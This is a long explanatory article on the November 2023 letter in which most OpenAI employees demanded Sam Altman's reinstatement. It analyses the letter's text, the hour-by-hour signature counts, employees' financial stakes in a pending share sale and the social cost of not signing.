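# What mass letters of support from AI lab employees show about a lab's culture

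## What did the November 2023 letter say, and how was it signed?

A mass statement is a declaration signed by a large share or number of an organisation's current employees. The best-known example from an AI lab is the letter of 20 November 2023, in which staff at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told the board to resign and reinstate Sam Altman, the chief executive it had dismissed three days earlier. By that evening 747 of about 770 employees had signed it, and Altman returned two days later.

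The letter matters because people have since cited it against former staff and directors who criticise OpenAI's culture, arguing that the critics are few and that nearly everyone signed. Six months after the letter, Goldman (2024), a reporter at Fortune, contrasted the unity of that week with the prominent insiders who had since quit and accused the company of abandoning its principles.

Lab culture means a lab's shared norms for treating risk, candour and dissent in daily work. The signature rate of a mass statement is the number of signers divided by the number of employees who could have signed.

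### The five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board continued to govern the whole company, including its commercial business. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The independent directors held no equity in the company.

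On Friday 17 November, Sutskever asked Altman to join a video meeting at noon, where the board told him he was fired, according to Brockman's account in Fortune (2023). In the public announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the directors explained the decision in one sentence, without examples. They wrote that, after a review, they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered them in their duties. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, later told staff in a leaked memo that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or anything to do with the company's safety practices, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023).

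Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman but intended to keep him as an employee. He quit the same day, and three senior researchers also resigned.

Altman and Brockman spent the weekend negotiating with the directors, and on Sunday Altman posted a photograph of himself at headquarters wearing a visitor's badge. That night the board told staff that he would not return, and replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Most employees skipped a video call to meet Shear, and some answered the invitation with vulgar emojis, according to a person who spoke to the New York Times (Metz, Mickle and Isaac, 2023, *OpenAI Staff Threatens Exodus, Jeopardizing Company’s Future*). Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced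 that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research unit at Microsoft. Engadget placed the hiring late Sunday night or early Monday morning.

The staff letter came out a few hours later. Shear promised to hire an independent investigator to look into the dismissal. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that the directors held out through Monday and were ready to test whether employees would quit. The Irish Times also ran the article, as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Meanwhile, investors were exploring legal action against the board. Late that night Anna Makanju, the vice president of global affairs, wrote to staff that "intense discussions" were continuing and would resume in the morning.

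By Wednesday 22 November the two sides had agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Brockman also returned, but neither man regained a seat on the board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. The new board later hired an outside law firm, which found that trust between Altman and the old directors had fundamentally broken down but that his conduct did not mandate his removal, as Fortune (2024) reported.

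### The text, clause by clause

The letter has six paragraphs and fewer than 400 words. Wired printed it in full in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*.

The signers began by praising OpenAI. They wrote that it led the world in AI, that its staff had built the best models, that its products had millions of users, and that until then it had never been in a stronger position.

The letter's second paragraph objects specifically to "the process" by which the directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. The signers wrote that this process had jeopardized the staff's work and "undermined our mission and company". They said the directors' conduct had shown that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI".

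The next three paragraphs give the executives' account of the weekend. In their telling, the leadership team listened to the board's concerns and tried to cooperate. It asked many times for specific facts and never received written evidence. It came to think that the directors were negotiating in bad faith, and suggested that they resign in favour of a qualified board. The directors then replaced Murati within two days of appointing her. They also told the leadership team that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Most of the signers cannot have witnessed any of this. They were vouching for their executives' report of meetings that a handful of people had attended, so the letter switches from "we" to "they" and "the leadership team".

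The letter's last paragraph contains two demands and a threat. The first demand is that all current directors resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd" (Hurd, a former congressman, had served on the board before). The second is that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman. The deal of 22 November met the second demand insofar as both men got their jobs back. It met the first only in part, because D'Angelo kept his board seat and Hurd did not get one.

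The wording of the threat is less firm than that day's headlines. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft unit. They then wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were positions for all OpenAI employees who wanted one, and that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board complied. Someone who signed could therefore point afterwards to either the "may" or the "will". According to Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, which relays a Business Insider report, Microsoft's assurance was verbal and not legally binding at the time. It was never tested, because the board gave way first.

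The letter makes no claim about how OpenAI handles risk, candour or dissent. The closest it comes is a statement in the opening paragraph that the staff's "work on AI safety and governance shapes global norms", which is about the company's influence on others, not how people inside it treat a warning or an objection. The board's complaint was about candour, and the signers wrote that they had seen no written evidence, but they did not write that Altman had been candid. His name appears three times, as someone the board had removed, should reinstate or might lose staff to, with no description of how he led. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* took the letter that day as a sign of the goodwill and faith Altman had earned among his staff. That may be a fair guess about the signers, but it is an inference from the number of names, as the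 text doesn't mention goodwill or faith.

### The count, hour by hour

VentureBeat reported that news of the letter broke before 6 am on Monday, with about 500 names on it. Wired's first version gave the number as 490, the same figure as in Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns*. The technology journalist Kara Swisher posted a copy and gave the count as "505 of 700". Her staff total was too low. Other reporters settled on about 770, which lowers the share of staff who had signed from 72 percent to 66.

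These first 500 signed very fast. Kerr (2023), in *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave over CEO Sam Altman's firing*, an NPR broadcast, reported that they signed on Sunday night. The published text mentions the "newly announced" Microsoft unit, so it must have been finished after Nadella announced the unit late that night. Unless people had been signing an earlier draft, nearly two thirds of the company signed within hours, overnight, after a weekend with little sleep.

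The remaining signatures came in during the working day. Vance, Ludlow and Savov, in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*, counted about 600 for Bloomberg. Maginative reported more than 650 at 11:45 am and more than 700 at 2:11 pm, without giving a time zone. Engadget reported "more than 700" at 2:33 pm Eastern time, so Maginative's times were probably Eastern too. The sequence below assumes they were and converts all times to those of San Francisco, where OpenAI has its offices.

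| Monday 20 November (Pacific time) | Names | Share of 770 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 6 am | about 500 | about 65% | VentureBeat |
| 8:45 am | over 650 | over 84% | Maginative |
| 11:11 am | over 700 | over 91% | Maginative |
| 2:10 pm | 738 | 96% | Wired |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

The reported totals differ mostly because they were taken at different times as the list grew. Some were already out of date when published. Maginative still reported 737 signatures at 6:58 pm, after Wired had already reported 738, and Silicon Republic (2023) noted that a published copy of the letter had 599 signatures when about 700 people had signed. The "95 percent" that Brockman and others later repeated matches Wired's afternoon figure.

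The best figure for the signature rate is 747 of 770, or 97 percent. It is the latest count of the day and came from people with direct knowledge, but they were anonymous. The headcount of 770 is also rounded, so the apparent total of 23 non-signers could easily be off by ten in either direction. For questions about particular people, a slightly earlier copy of the list is more useful, because the New York Times published it and outsiders could check its 702 names one by one.

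About 240 of the 747 signers, nearly a third, added their names after the letter was in the news with some 500 signatures. They faced a different decision from the first signers, who signed during the night, because they knew that most of their colleagues had joined and that the press was counting signatures.

### Who wrote it, and who could see the names

Only the outline of how the letter was drafted is known. Business Insider later reported that a group of long-serving employees with considerable standing in the company wrote the text. Consistent with this, VentureBeat described it as a letter from twelve high-ranking employees, including Sutskever, with the support of hundreds more. Murati also signed. The initiative seems to have come from near the top, and the text closely follows the leadership team's version of events, though this does not make the letter a management document.

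The letter spread through channels that staff had been using since Friday. Two employees told Metz and colleagues that staff had planned their next steps in private group chats and video calls. Brockman recalled in *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* that many left the office after the dismissal and gathered at homes around the Bay Area, where they gave speeches in backyards about what to do next. When word came on Sunday night that Altman would not return, some stayed up until morning debating what to do. Dozens publicly showed their allegiance hours before there was a letter to sign, posting the same sentence on X under their own names, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The timing was also bad for anyone who wanted time to think, because Thanksgiving was three days away and outside investors were halfway through an arranged purchase of employees'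 shares that, according to Fortune (2023), valued the company at $86 billion.

The letter was on an internal message board, according to three people who spoke to Metz and colleagues. People signed it in a shared online document, and Brockman remembered so many adding their names at once that Google Docs briefly crashed. Anyone with access to such a file can read the list as it grows and see whose names are missing. There is no sign of a secret ballot or any way to support the letter anonymously.

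The letter became public on Monday morning, when Swisher published a copy with the names of the first signers. Within hours, readers on internet forums were checking which of OpenAI's safety researchers had not yet signed. In September 2024, the firm Live Data used the 702 published names to check which signers had left OpenAI, an analysis that Sherwood News reported.

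## What is the case for reading the letter as the staff's real opinion?

OpenAI's board has cited the letter as evidence of what the staff wanted. On 28 May 2024, The TED AI Show podcast released an interview in which Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the old board and sometimes lying to it. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, sent the podcast a written reply, which the host read at the end of the episode.

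Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* printed Taylor's reply in full. Taylor wrote that he was disappointed to see Toner return to the matter, cited the review by the law firm WilmerHale, and added that "over 95% of employees, including senior leadership, asked for Sam's reinstatement" and for the old board's resignation. Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) repeated the figure that day. *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster* (Tong, 2024) reports that OpenAI pointed to Taylor's statement when Reuters asked about the interview.

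Taylor's figure is correct, and he described the letter's two demands accurately, but he didn't explain how they answered Toner. Her main charge was that Altman had misinformed the directors, and most of the staff could not have known what he told the board. The figure is a better answer to her other charge, that executives had complained of a toxic atmosphere around him. If the whole company had felt that way, it would be odd for nearly everyone to ask for him back. Taylor also had a personal interest, since the signers had named him as the kind of director they wanted.

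Other defenders of Altman have made different arguments. Fortune (2023) quoted Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blaming the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement whose followers tend to urge caution about advanced AI. Two days after the podcast, Taylor and Summers answered an article by Toner and McCauley in The Economist. They vouched for Altman from their own dealings with him, calling him "highly forthcoming", as Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported. In May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he had misled people in business. In the exchange DW reported, Altman replied that he believed he was honest and trustworthy, and did not mention the staff.

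Taylor's use of the letter was brief, but there is a serious argument behind it. It rests on how many people signed, what they knew, what some of their colleagues had already given up, and how the board had behaved.

### Few critics, many signers

People who choose to criticise their employer in public may be unlike the colleagues who stay quiet. OpenAI's public critics have also been few. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter about AI risks (discussed in Newton, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court to hear them in Musk's lawsuit (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). At the trial, Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said that Altman was not trustworthy. Even with no overlap,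 these groups total 30 people from OpenAI, or one for every 25 signers of the November 2023 letter.

Even a contented company would probably have a few critics. If 97 percent of OpenAI's 770 employees had been happy with how it was run, 23 would still have been unhappy, enough to write both the open letter of 2024 and the court filing of 2025. Reporters looking for critics would find them, and readers could not tell from the coverage whether they spoke for 3 percent of the staff or half.

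Missing responses could barely distort the letter's result, because 747 of about 770 employees signed it. If every signature was honest, support for Altman's return was at least 97 percent, even if all 23 non-signers opposed it. It could have been as high as 100 percent, since the non-signers may have agreed with the letter but been asleep or on holiday. Few staff surveys come close to that precision, because many employees never answer them.

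However, a high signature rate rules out only errors from who answered, and not errors from untruthful answers. Even a survey with a perfect response rate would mislead if people had reasons to hide their views.

Some selection also happened before the letter, which covers only people who worked at OpenAI on 20 November 2023. Anyone who had already left over a disagreement with Altman could neither sign nor refuse to sign. Altman also told the podcaster Lex Fridman in an interview that he approved every hire. If a chief executive has picked his workforce and his opponents have had years to leave, the remaining staff will probably like him more than a random group of AI researchers would. This selection doesn't make the staff's support any less real, but it makes near-unanimity less surprising and gives former employees some evidence that the signers lacked.

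The count of critics is probably also too low. The 2024 group wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. It is therefore hard to compare the 30 critics with the 747 signers, because the critics had to overcome an obstacle to speak, while colleagues had asked the signers to add their names.

### What the signers knew

The number of signatures matters because the signers knew the company firsthand. They worked there every day, while the independent directors had other jobs and met Altman mainly as board members. Toner's account supports this. She told the podcast that a chief executive is a board's "main conduit to the company", which is why she thought it impossible to work with one whose word the directors could not trust. A director who relies on the chief executive for information sees little of how teams make decisions or how managers react to bad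 news, which engineers see every week.

The directors did have evidence from senior people inside the company, though. Fortune (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written them a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati testified that Altman had told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

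These complaints are about how Altman treated a few senior colleagues. Most of the 747 signers were not in those meetings and would not have seen the memo. They knew him from company-wide meetings, product launches and what they heard from their managers, and their experience of him may have been entirely good.

The staff were well placed to judge what it was like to work at OpenAI, including how their own teams dealt with risk and disagreement, but the argument from knowledge is weak on whether Altman had been candid with the board. The directors had said they dismissed him because he had not been. Signing the letter did not involve answering either question.

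### Resignations before the letter

Some employees did more than sign the letter. Three senior researchers resigned on the Friday evening, after Brockman did. According to The Information, they were Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor, who had been at the company for seven years.

The four men resigned more than two days before the letter. Colleagues had no list of names to check, Microsoft had not yet offered anyone a job, and Altman's return was far from certain. The share sale was also still under way, so resigning could cost them a lot of money. Their resignations are good evidence of their views, because someone who did not hold those views would have had little reason to take that risk. The signers, by contrast, only wrote that they might resign, and by then they had been promised jobs elsewhere.

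Brockman had a grievance of his own, because the board had already removed him as chairman, as Data Center Dynamics noted. Pachocki and Sidor had worked with him on an AI system that played the video game Dota 2, according to The Verge's *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023), and they may have left partly out of loyalty to him. Madry's departure is harder to explain this way, because he had joined only in May 2023 and had no long history with Brockman or Altman. His job was to look for dangers in OpenAI's models, so he can't easily be dismissed as caring only about the company's growth.

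More resignations followed on Sunday night. After Sutskever told staff that Altman would not be returning, dozens of employees announced internally that they were quitting, according to a person who spoke to The Information. The news from Microsoft came later, as an update to The Information's article. If "dozens" meant 40 people, about 5 percent of the company had announced they were leaving before they knew where Altman was going.

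Quitting was less risky for these employees than it would be for most workers. Google and other rivals had been trying to recruit OpenAI staff for two days, and Altman was already discussing a new company that some employees wanted to join. An internal announcement is also easier to take back than a signed contract with a competitor, and the report rests on one anonymous source.

Even with these discounts, the resignations show that a group of employees, some of them very senior, already felt strongly enough to leave. That rules out the idea that the letter created the revolt, with organisers pressing an indifferent workforce into line on Sunday night. But the resignations don't show how the other 700 or so felt, because people who resign on principle are self-selected, just as public critics are.

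### A dismissal without reasons

The staff also had an obvious complaint that had nothing to do with money or pressure. A board that most of them barely knew had removed a popular chief executive at the height of the company's success, with a one-sentence explanation. The directors were reluctant to say more, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. They did have specific reasons. For example, Altman had told them that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, but Toner later learned it had approved only one. The staff heard no such details before they signed.

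People on different sides of the dispute agreed that the board had handled Altman's dismissal badly. Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, said the process had "seriously damaged our trust", in a statement that PYMNTS quoted. Despite her complaints about Altman, Murati wanted him to stay and pressed the board for a fuller justification, Khaleej Times reported. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the directors had meant well but had been wrong to dismiss Altman. He added that even if they had been right, they would have owed the staff a clear explanation.

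An employee could also worry that a board willing to remove the chief executive without warning might treat anyone else the same way. The comparison is inexact, because a board's main power is to replace the chief executive and it rarely deals with ordinary staff. But employees had little else to judge the directors by that weekend. The signers wrote that they were "unable to work for or with people that lack competence, judgement and care", according to the text printed in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

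David Hornbein made this case well in a 2023 online discussion of the letter. He asked readers to imagine being an engineer at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, who has always loved rockets and works long hours and Saturdays because Musk seems to be the person getting them built. In his scenario, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, then charges Musk with fraud. SpaceX's board negotiates with the prosecutors, dismisses him, and puts Gwynne Shotwell, a respected executive, in charge.

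Hornbein asked readers to imagine working at Musk's rocket company after its board has voted to remove him. You like Shotwell, but you worry that the company will become slow and ordinary without Musk. Your colleagues are angry and afraid, and there is a rumour that he is starting a new rocket company. Shotwell then resigns in protest and signs an open letter calling for his return. A director who voted to remove him also signs, and calls his own vote a huge mistake. Finally, a colleague messages you that she has signed because she believes in Musk and in settling other planets, and asks if you want to sign too. Hornbein ended by asking how you would feel.

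Many people in the story would sign, even though nobody has threatened or paid them. The story closely parallels the real events, with Shotwell standing for Murati and the repentant director for Sutskever. One reader replied that the case for signing the real letter was even stronger, since no prosecutor had charged Altman with anything.

Hornbein's story shows that an ordinary employee could have signed the OpenAI letter freely and meant it. It can't show how many of the 747 signers did so, and it leaves out the share sale and the public list of names. The story also helps the critics, because the engineer's signature is no evidence about whether Musk committed fraud. Musk may well be guilty in the story, but the engineer has no idea whether he is, and signs for the sake of the rockets and on the word of trusted colleagues.

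### How many signatures would have to be insincere?

Of the company's 770 employees, 747 signed the letter. If 362 of them signed without wanting what it demanded, the remaining 385 signers would still be exactly half of the staff. A critic who claims that most of the staff did not really want Altman back therefore has to believe that at least 363 signatures, more than 48 percent, were insincere. An error of ten in the staff total would change that threshold by only five signatures.

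Even if we discount every signature added after the letter was in the news, assuming that all of those people were just following the crowd, about 500 remain. Of those, 115, or 23 percent, would have to be insincere to bring the number of sincere signers down to half the staff.

These numbers are large but not impossible. It would be extraordinary for 363 people to misreport their views in the same direction on the same night for private, unrelated reasons, but pressure can act on hundreds of people at once. The calculation shows how widespread insincere signing would have to have been, and we need other evidence to tell whether it was.

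In this calculation, a signature is sincere if the person wanted the demand met, for whatever reason. Someone who signed to protect the value of their shares counts as sincere, and so does someone who thought Altman was a poor leader but feared that the company would collapse without him. Only a person who would have preferred the board to win, or who didn't care, counts as insincere. By that definition it would be very hard to find 363 insincere signatures, so it is reasonable to conclude that a majority of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman to return and the directors to go.

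The same definition limits what we can conclude from that majority, because it groups together people with very different opinions of Altman. Sutskever, the clearest example, had accused Altman in writing of lying and had voted to dismiss him. He testified in 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. By this definition, his signature is as sincere as that of an employee who admired and trusted Altman.

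## What did employees stand to lose in money?

OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of him. The company paid them partly in claims on its future profits, and outside investors were about to buy some of those claims for about three times what they had sold for in April. By the Monday of the letter, reporters considered the new sale unlikely unless he returned.

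### Profit units and tender offers

In 2023 OpenAI gave its employees profit participation units (PPUs) in place of ordinary shares. Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* describes these units as essentially rights to future profits. Siegler points out in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI* that nobody owned equity in OpenAI at the time. Even Microsoft had only a right to 49 percent of the profits.

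Employees earned their PPUs in instalments, a process called vesting. Staff at a listed company can sell vested shares whenever the stock market is open, but OpenAI staff had to wait for a tender offer. This is an arranged sale in which outside investors buy shares or similar interests from a private company's employees. The company issues no new equity in such a sale (CNBC, 2023), and the investors' money goes to the employees.

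OpenAI decided when to hold these sales and who could take part. New hires reportedly had to wait two years before they could sell, and the company capped the growth of each unit at ten times its original value. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* describes documents, published by Vox in 2024, in which OpenAI warned a departing employee that he might be unable to sell his equity if he refused to sign an exit agreement. OpenAI responded that it was changing its paperwork. An employee could therefore hold valuable equity for years and still depend on the company for a chance to sell it.

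### The Thrive Capital sale

Some employees had already sold units that year. Mathews (2023) reports in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that investors bought $300 million worth in April 2023, at a price that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. The Information put the April valuation at $27 billion.

About six months later Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm led by Josh Kushner, began arranging a second sale. The Information first reported a valuation of at least $80 billion, more than 60 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. Later reports put it at $86 billion. The Information reported that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of units, and possibly more, from employees and other holders. Divided equally among 770 employees, $1 billion would come to about $1.3 million each. The real average for current staff must have been lower, because former employees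 were also planning to sell.

OpenAI's rules on how much each person could sell in this offer are not public. In a later sale in December 2024, the company let eligible current employees sell up to $10 million each but guaranteed former employees only $2 million, according to Fortune (2024). The limits in 2023 may have been different.

When the board dismissed Altman, the offer had about two weeks left and the investors had not yet wired any money. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected the sale to fail or the price to drop. That night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Monday, with both men apparently bound for Microsoft, Fortune described the sale as "as good as dead" without Altman. After his reinstatement late on Tuesday, the sale was back on track.

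Within five days, expectations for the sale fell and recovered twice, along with Altman's chances of returning, and staff could easily see the connection. The cause is less clear, because investors may have feared an exodus of researchers, which the letter itself threatened, as much as the loss of one executive.

OpenAI gave employees an extra month, until 5 January, to decide whether to sell their shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023). *Open AI gives employees more time to cash out their shares*, from the newsletter Ben's Bites, reported that some investors had dropped out after the dismissal but enough demand remained to cover the deal. The sale closed in February 2024. Gulf News gave the final valuation as $86 billion, while Reuters' *OpenAI valued at $80 billion after deal, NYT reports* (2024) relayed a figure of "$80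 billion or more". Sellers seem to have received roughly the price they had expected in October.

Keeping the shares turned out to be even more profitable. In 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. That is nearly ten times the 2023 valuation, though any new shares OpenAI issued in between would have reduced each holder's gain. The employees who signed the letter could not have counted on such a rise.

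### What did Microsoft promise?

In theory, employees could have followed Altman to Microsoft without losing money. According to documents from Musk's lawsuit reported by GeekWire, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., by Saturday evening. The company estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. Nadella later confirmed the estimate in a deposition.

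Siegler quotes a report on the text messages behind the figure, in which Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units. The two accounts differ on which equity Microsoft would have covered. If it had covered only unvested equity, staff would have lost the value of their vested units, which were the only ones they could sell.

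Even if investors in the Thrive sale had bought the full $1 billion from current employees, that would have been only 4 percent of the staff's estimated $25 billion stake. Most of their wealth would have stayed in OpenAI, so they had a much larger interest in the company's survival than in the sale. The average comes to about $32 million per employee, but a few early employees probably held a large part of the total. Sutskever alone had a vested stake of $4 billion, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup*.

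The signers knew none of these figures. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them of jobs, with no mention of pay. Only on Tuesday, the day after 747 people had signed, did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly offer OpenAI's staff a role "that matches your compensation", in a post on X quoted in The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*. The post put a verbal promise in writing, but it was not a contract, and Scott didn't say whether "compensation" included PPUs. According to Sohail, one employee thought Microsoft was unlikely to pay staff for the equity they gave up.

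### One employee's position

Sohail, citing Business Insider, reports that OpenAI typically paid a base salary of $300,000 and granted equity worth $2 million over four years, though some people received much more. Suppose an engineer joined on those terms in November 2021. Two years later, half of her units have vested and she has just become eligible to sell. For simplicity, assume her whole grant is worth $2 million at the price Thrive has offered.

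| Outcome | Vested units | Unvested units |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and the sale closes | up to $1 million in cash | $1 million on paper |
| Altman stays away and OpenAI falls back to its April valuation | about $337,000 on paper | about $337,000 on paper |
| Altman stays away and OpenAI collapses | nothing | nothing |
| Staff move and Microsoft matches pay and unvested equity | probably nothing | $1 million from Microsoft, over two years |
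| Staff move and Microsoft matches salaries only | probably nothing | nothing |

Her salary was in little danger. According to Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, rivals including Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, were eager to hire OpenAI's staff. Her PPUs, worth more than six years of base salary, would have been harder to replace. Even moving to Microsoft on fairly generous terms could have cost her $1 million.

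She also had a financial reason to sign even if she wasn't sure the company would collapse. A one-in-ten chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $200,000, and signing the letter took about a minute.

### What employees said about the money

In December 2023 Business Insider reported on the staff's motives, based on anonymous interviews with current and former employees. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) quotes one of them as saying that Altman "is not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. A former employee who was still in touch with staff called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". A current employee dismissed Microsoft as the biggest and slowest of the major technology companies. Some employees also said they had felt pressure to sign.

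Sohail cites "several" sources, and DailyAI gives no number. The remarks they report could come from as few as two people, a current employee and a former one. The person who called the threat a bluff may have left before November and been repeating what friends said. The interviews show that some employees were thinking about money, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

Employees were bluffing mainly about where they would go. DailyAI reports that, according to insiders, staff were ready to leave but hoped to join other AI start-ups. That makes the threat weaker evidence of personal loyalty to Altman, who was going to Microsoft. An employee who wanted above all to work for him would have had a good reason to follow him there, however slow Microsoft was.

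Money came up again in 2025, when OpenAI was trying to restructure its for-profit business and needed to avoid a challenge from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofits and community groups opposed the plan and wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in April. On 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page letter defending the company.

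The lawyers accused the coalition of denigrating the November 2023 "outpouring of support for Altman" by portraying it as a "cash grab" motivated solely by employees' "financial stakes". They wrote that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim".

A former employee who had signed the November 2023 letter told the journalist Garrison Lovely that this was "a blatant lie". "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included," they wrote, adding that the company had been in the middle of a tender offer. Staff had repeatedly discussed, in person and on Slack, how events would affect the sale. The former employee also said that many colleagues had not really trusted Altman and had signed because they thought the company would otherwise die.

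The lawyers were denying that employees signed "solely" for money, and the former employee's account doesn't show that they did. A signer can worry about a share sale and also think that the board has behaved badly. But "zero support" was an overstatement, because Business Insider had published testimony about the financial motive seventeen months earlier. The lawyers were also arguing for a client that needed the attorney general's goodwill.

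The former employee is also anonymous and may have been one of Business Insider's sources, so the two accounts might not be independent. But they had signed the letter, admitted a personal stake and described conversations that left a written record. OpenAI could search its Slack archive to see how many people asked about the sale before signing.

### How much does the money explain?

Suppose two engineers each have $1 million in vested units. One admires Altman, while the other has watched him mislead colleagues and doesn't trust him. Both can expect to sell their units if he returns and may get nothing if he doesn't. If both sign the letter, an outsider who knows what they stood to gain can't tell from their signatures which one admires him.

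This is why the money weakens the letter as evidence of what staff thought of Altman. It doesn't make the signatures insincere, since both engineers want him back. The admiring one would have signed with no money at stake, so the fact that someone stood to profit doesn't show that they signed for that reason.

Some employees' financial calculations also included a judgement of Altman. Those who expected the share sale to fail without him believed that investors would pay far more for a company he ran. They may have been right to value him as a fundraiser and public face for OpenAI. But that opinion has little to do with the lab's culture, because a chief executive can be excellent at raising money and still react badly when a researcher brings him a warning.

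Money is a poor explanation for some of what happened that week. Sutskever had $4 billion at stake, more than almost anyone else at the company, yet he voted to dismiss Altman. He may not have foreseen how the vote would affect OpenAI's value. By Monday he could see the effect, and he signed the letter. His signing is equally consistent with a financial motive and with his own explanation that he wanted to save the company.

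The money also explains why employees wanted the letter to succeed better than it explains why nearly all of them signed it. One name among 700 was unlikely to change the board's mind, and non-signers could presumably have sold their units in the same offer, so an employee who cared only about money had no clear reason to sign. But signing was easy, and colleagues could see who had not done it.

Comparing how often employees with large and small holdings signed would help show whether money was the main motive. If it was, those with little at stake should have signed less often. However, there are no published signature rates by length of service or size of holding. A researcher could estimate start dates for the 702 people on the published list from their online profiles, but their holdings are private.

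Only 23 of the 770 employees did not sign. Suppose that 200 employees were too new to sell anything. At least 177 of them, or nearly nine in ten, must then have signed. Unless the group was much smaller than that, most people who could not have made money from the Thrive sale signed anyway.

Recent hires also had a stake in the company's value. An employee who received $2 million of PPUs at the April 2023 price would have held about $5.9 million on paper at the $86 billion valuation, ignoring dilution. Almost none of it had vested by November, and she could not have sold any that winter, but she would have lost all of it if OpenAI had collapsed. On paper she had more to lose than the engineer who joined in 2021. A lower signature rate among recent hires would therefore suggest that the cash sale was a motive, but an equal rate would not rule out money. Ruling it out would require a comparison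 with employees who held no PPUs, if OpenAI had any such employees.

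## What did it cost not to sign?

An employee who didn't sign the letter probably lost no money, because the share sale depended on Altman's return and not on any one signature. Not signing could still have hurt the employee's relationships at work or career, since colleagues could see who was missing from the list, and so could Altman if he came back.

### A shrinking group of non-signers

When the letter had 505 names, about 265 employees had not signed. By the end of the day, only about 23 had not. Identifying the holdouts in the morning would have taken time and a staff directory, but by evening most managers could have spotted a missing name in their own team.

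Employees who hadn't signed also lost an excuse as the hours passed. Before 6 am, most of them were presumably asleep. If 15 employees had firmly decided not to sign and everyone else was going to sign eventually, a colleague who noticed that someone was missing would have had a 6 percent chance of having found a refuser at 505 names, and a 65 percent chance at 747.

An employee with no strong view of the dispute also had a reason to sign. If Altman returned, non-signers would be on a short list of people who had not supported the chief executive. If the board won, signing would hardly hurt them, because the directors could not punish 700 people and keep the company running. Signing was the safer choice in both cases, and it became safer as the list grew. Many employees could also see their own boss's name on the letter, because much of the senior leadership had signed.

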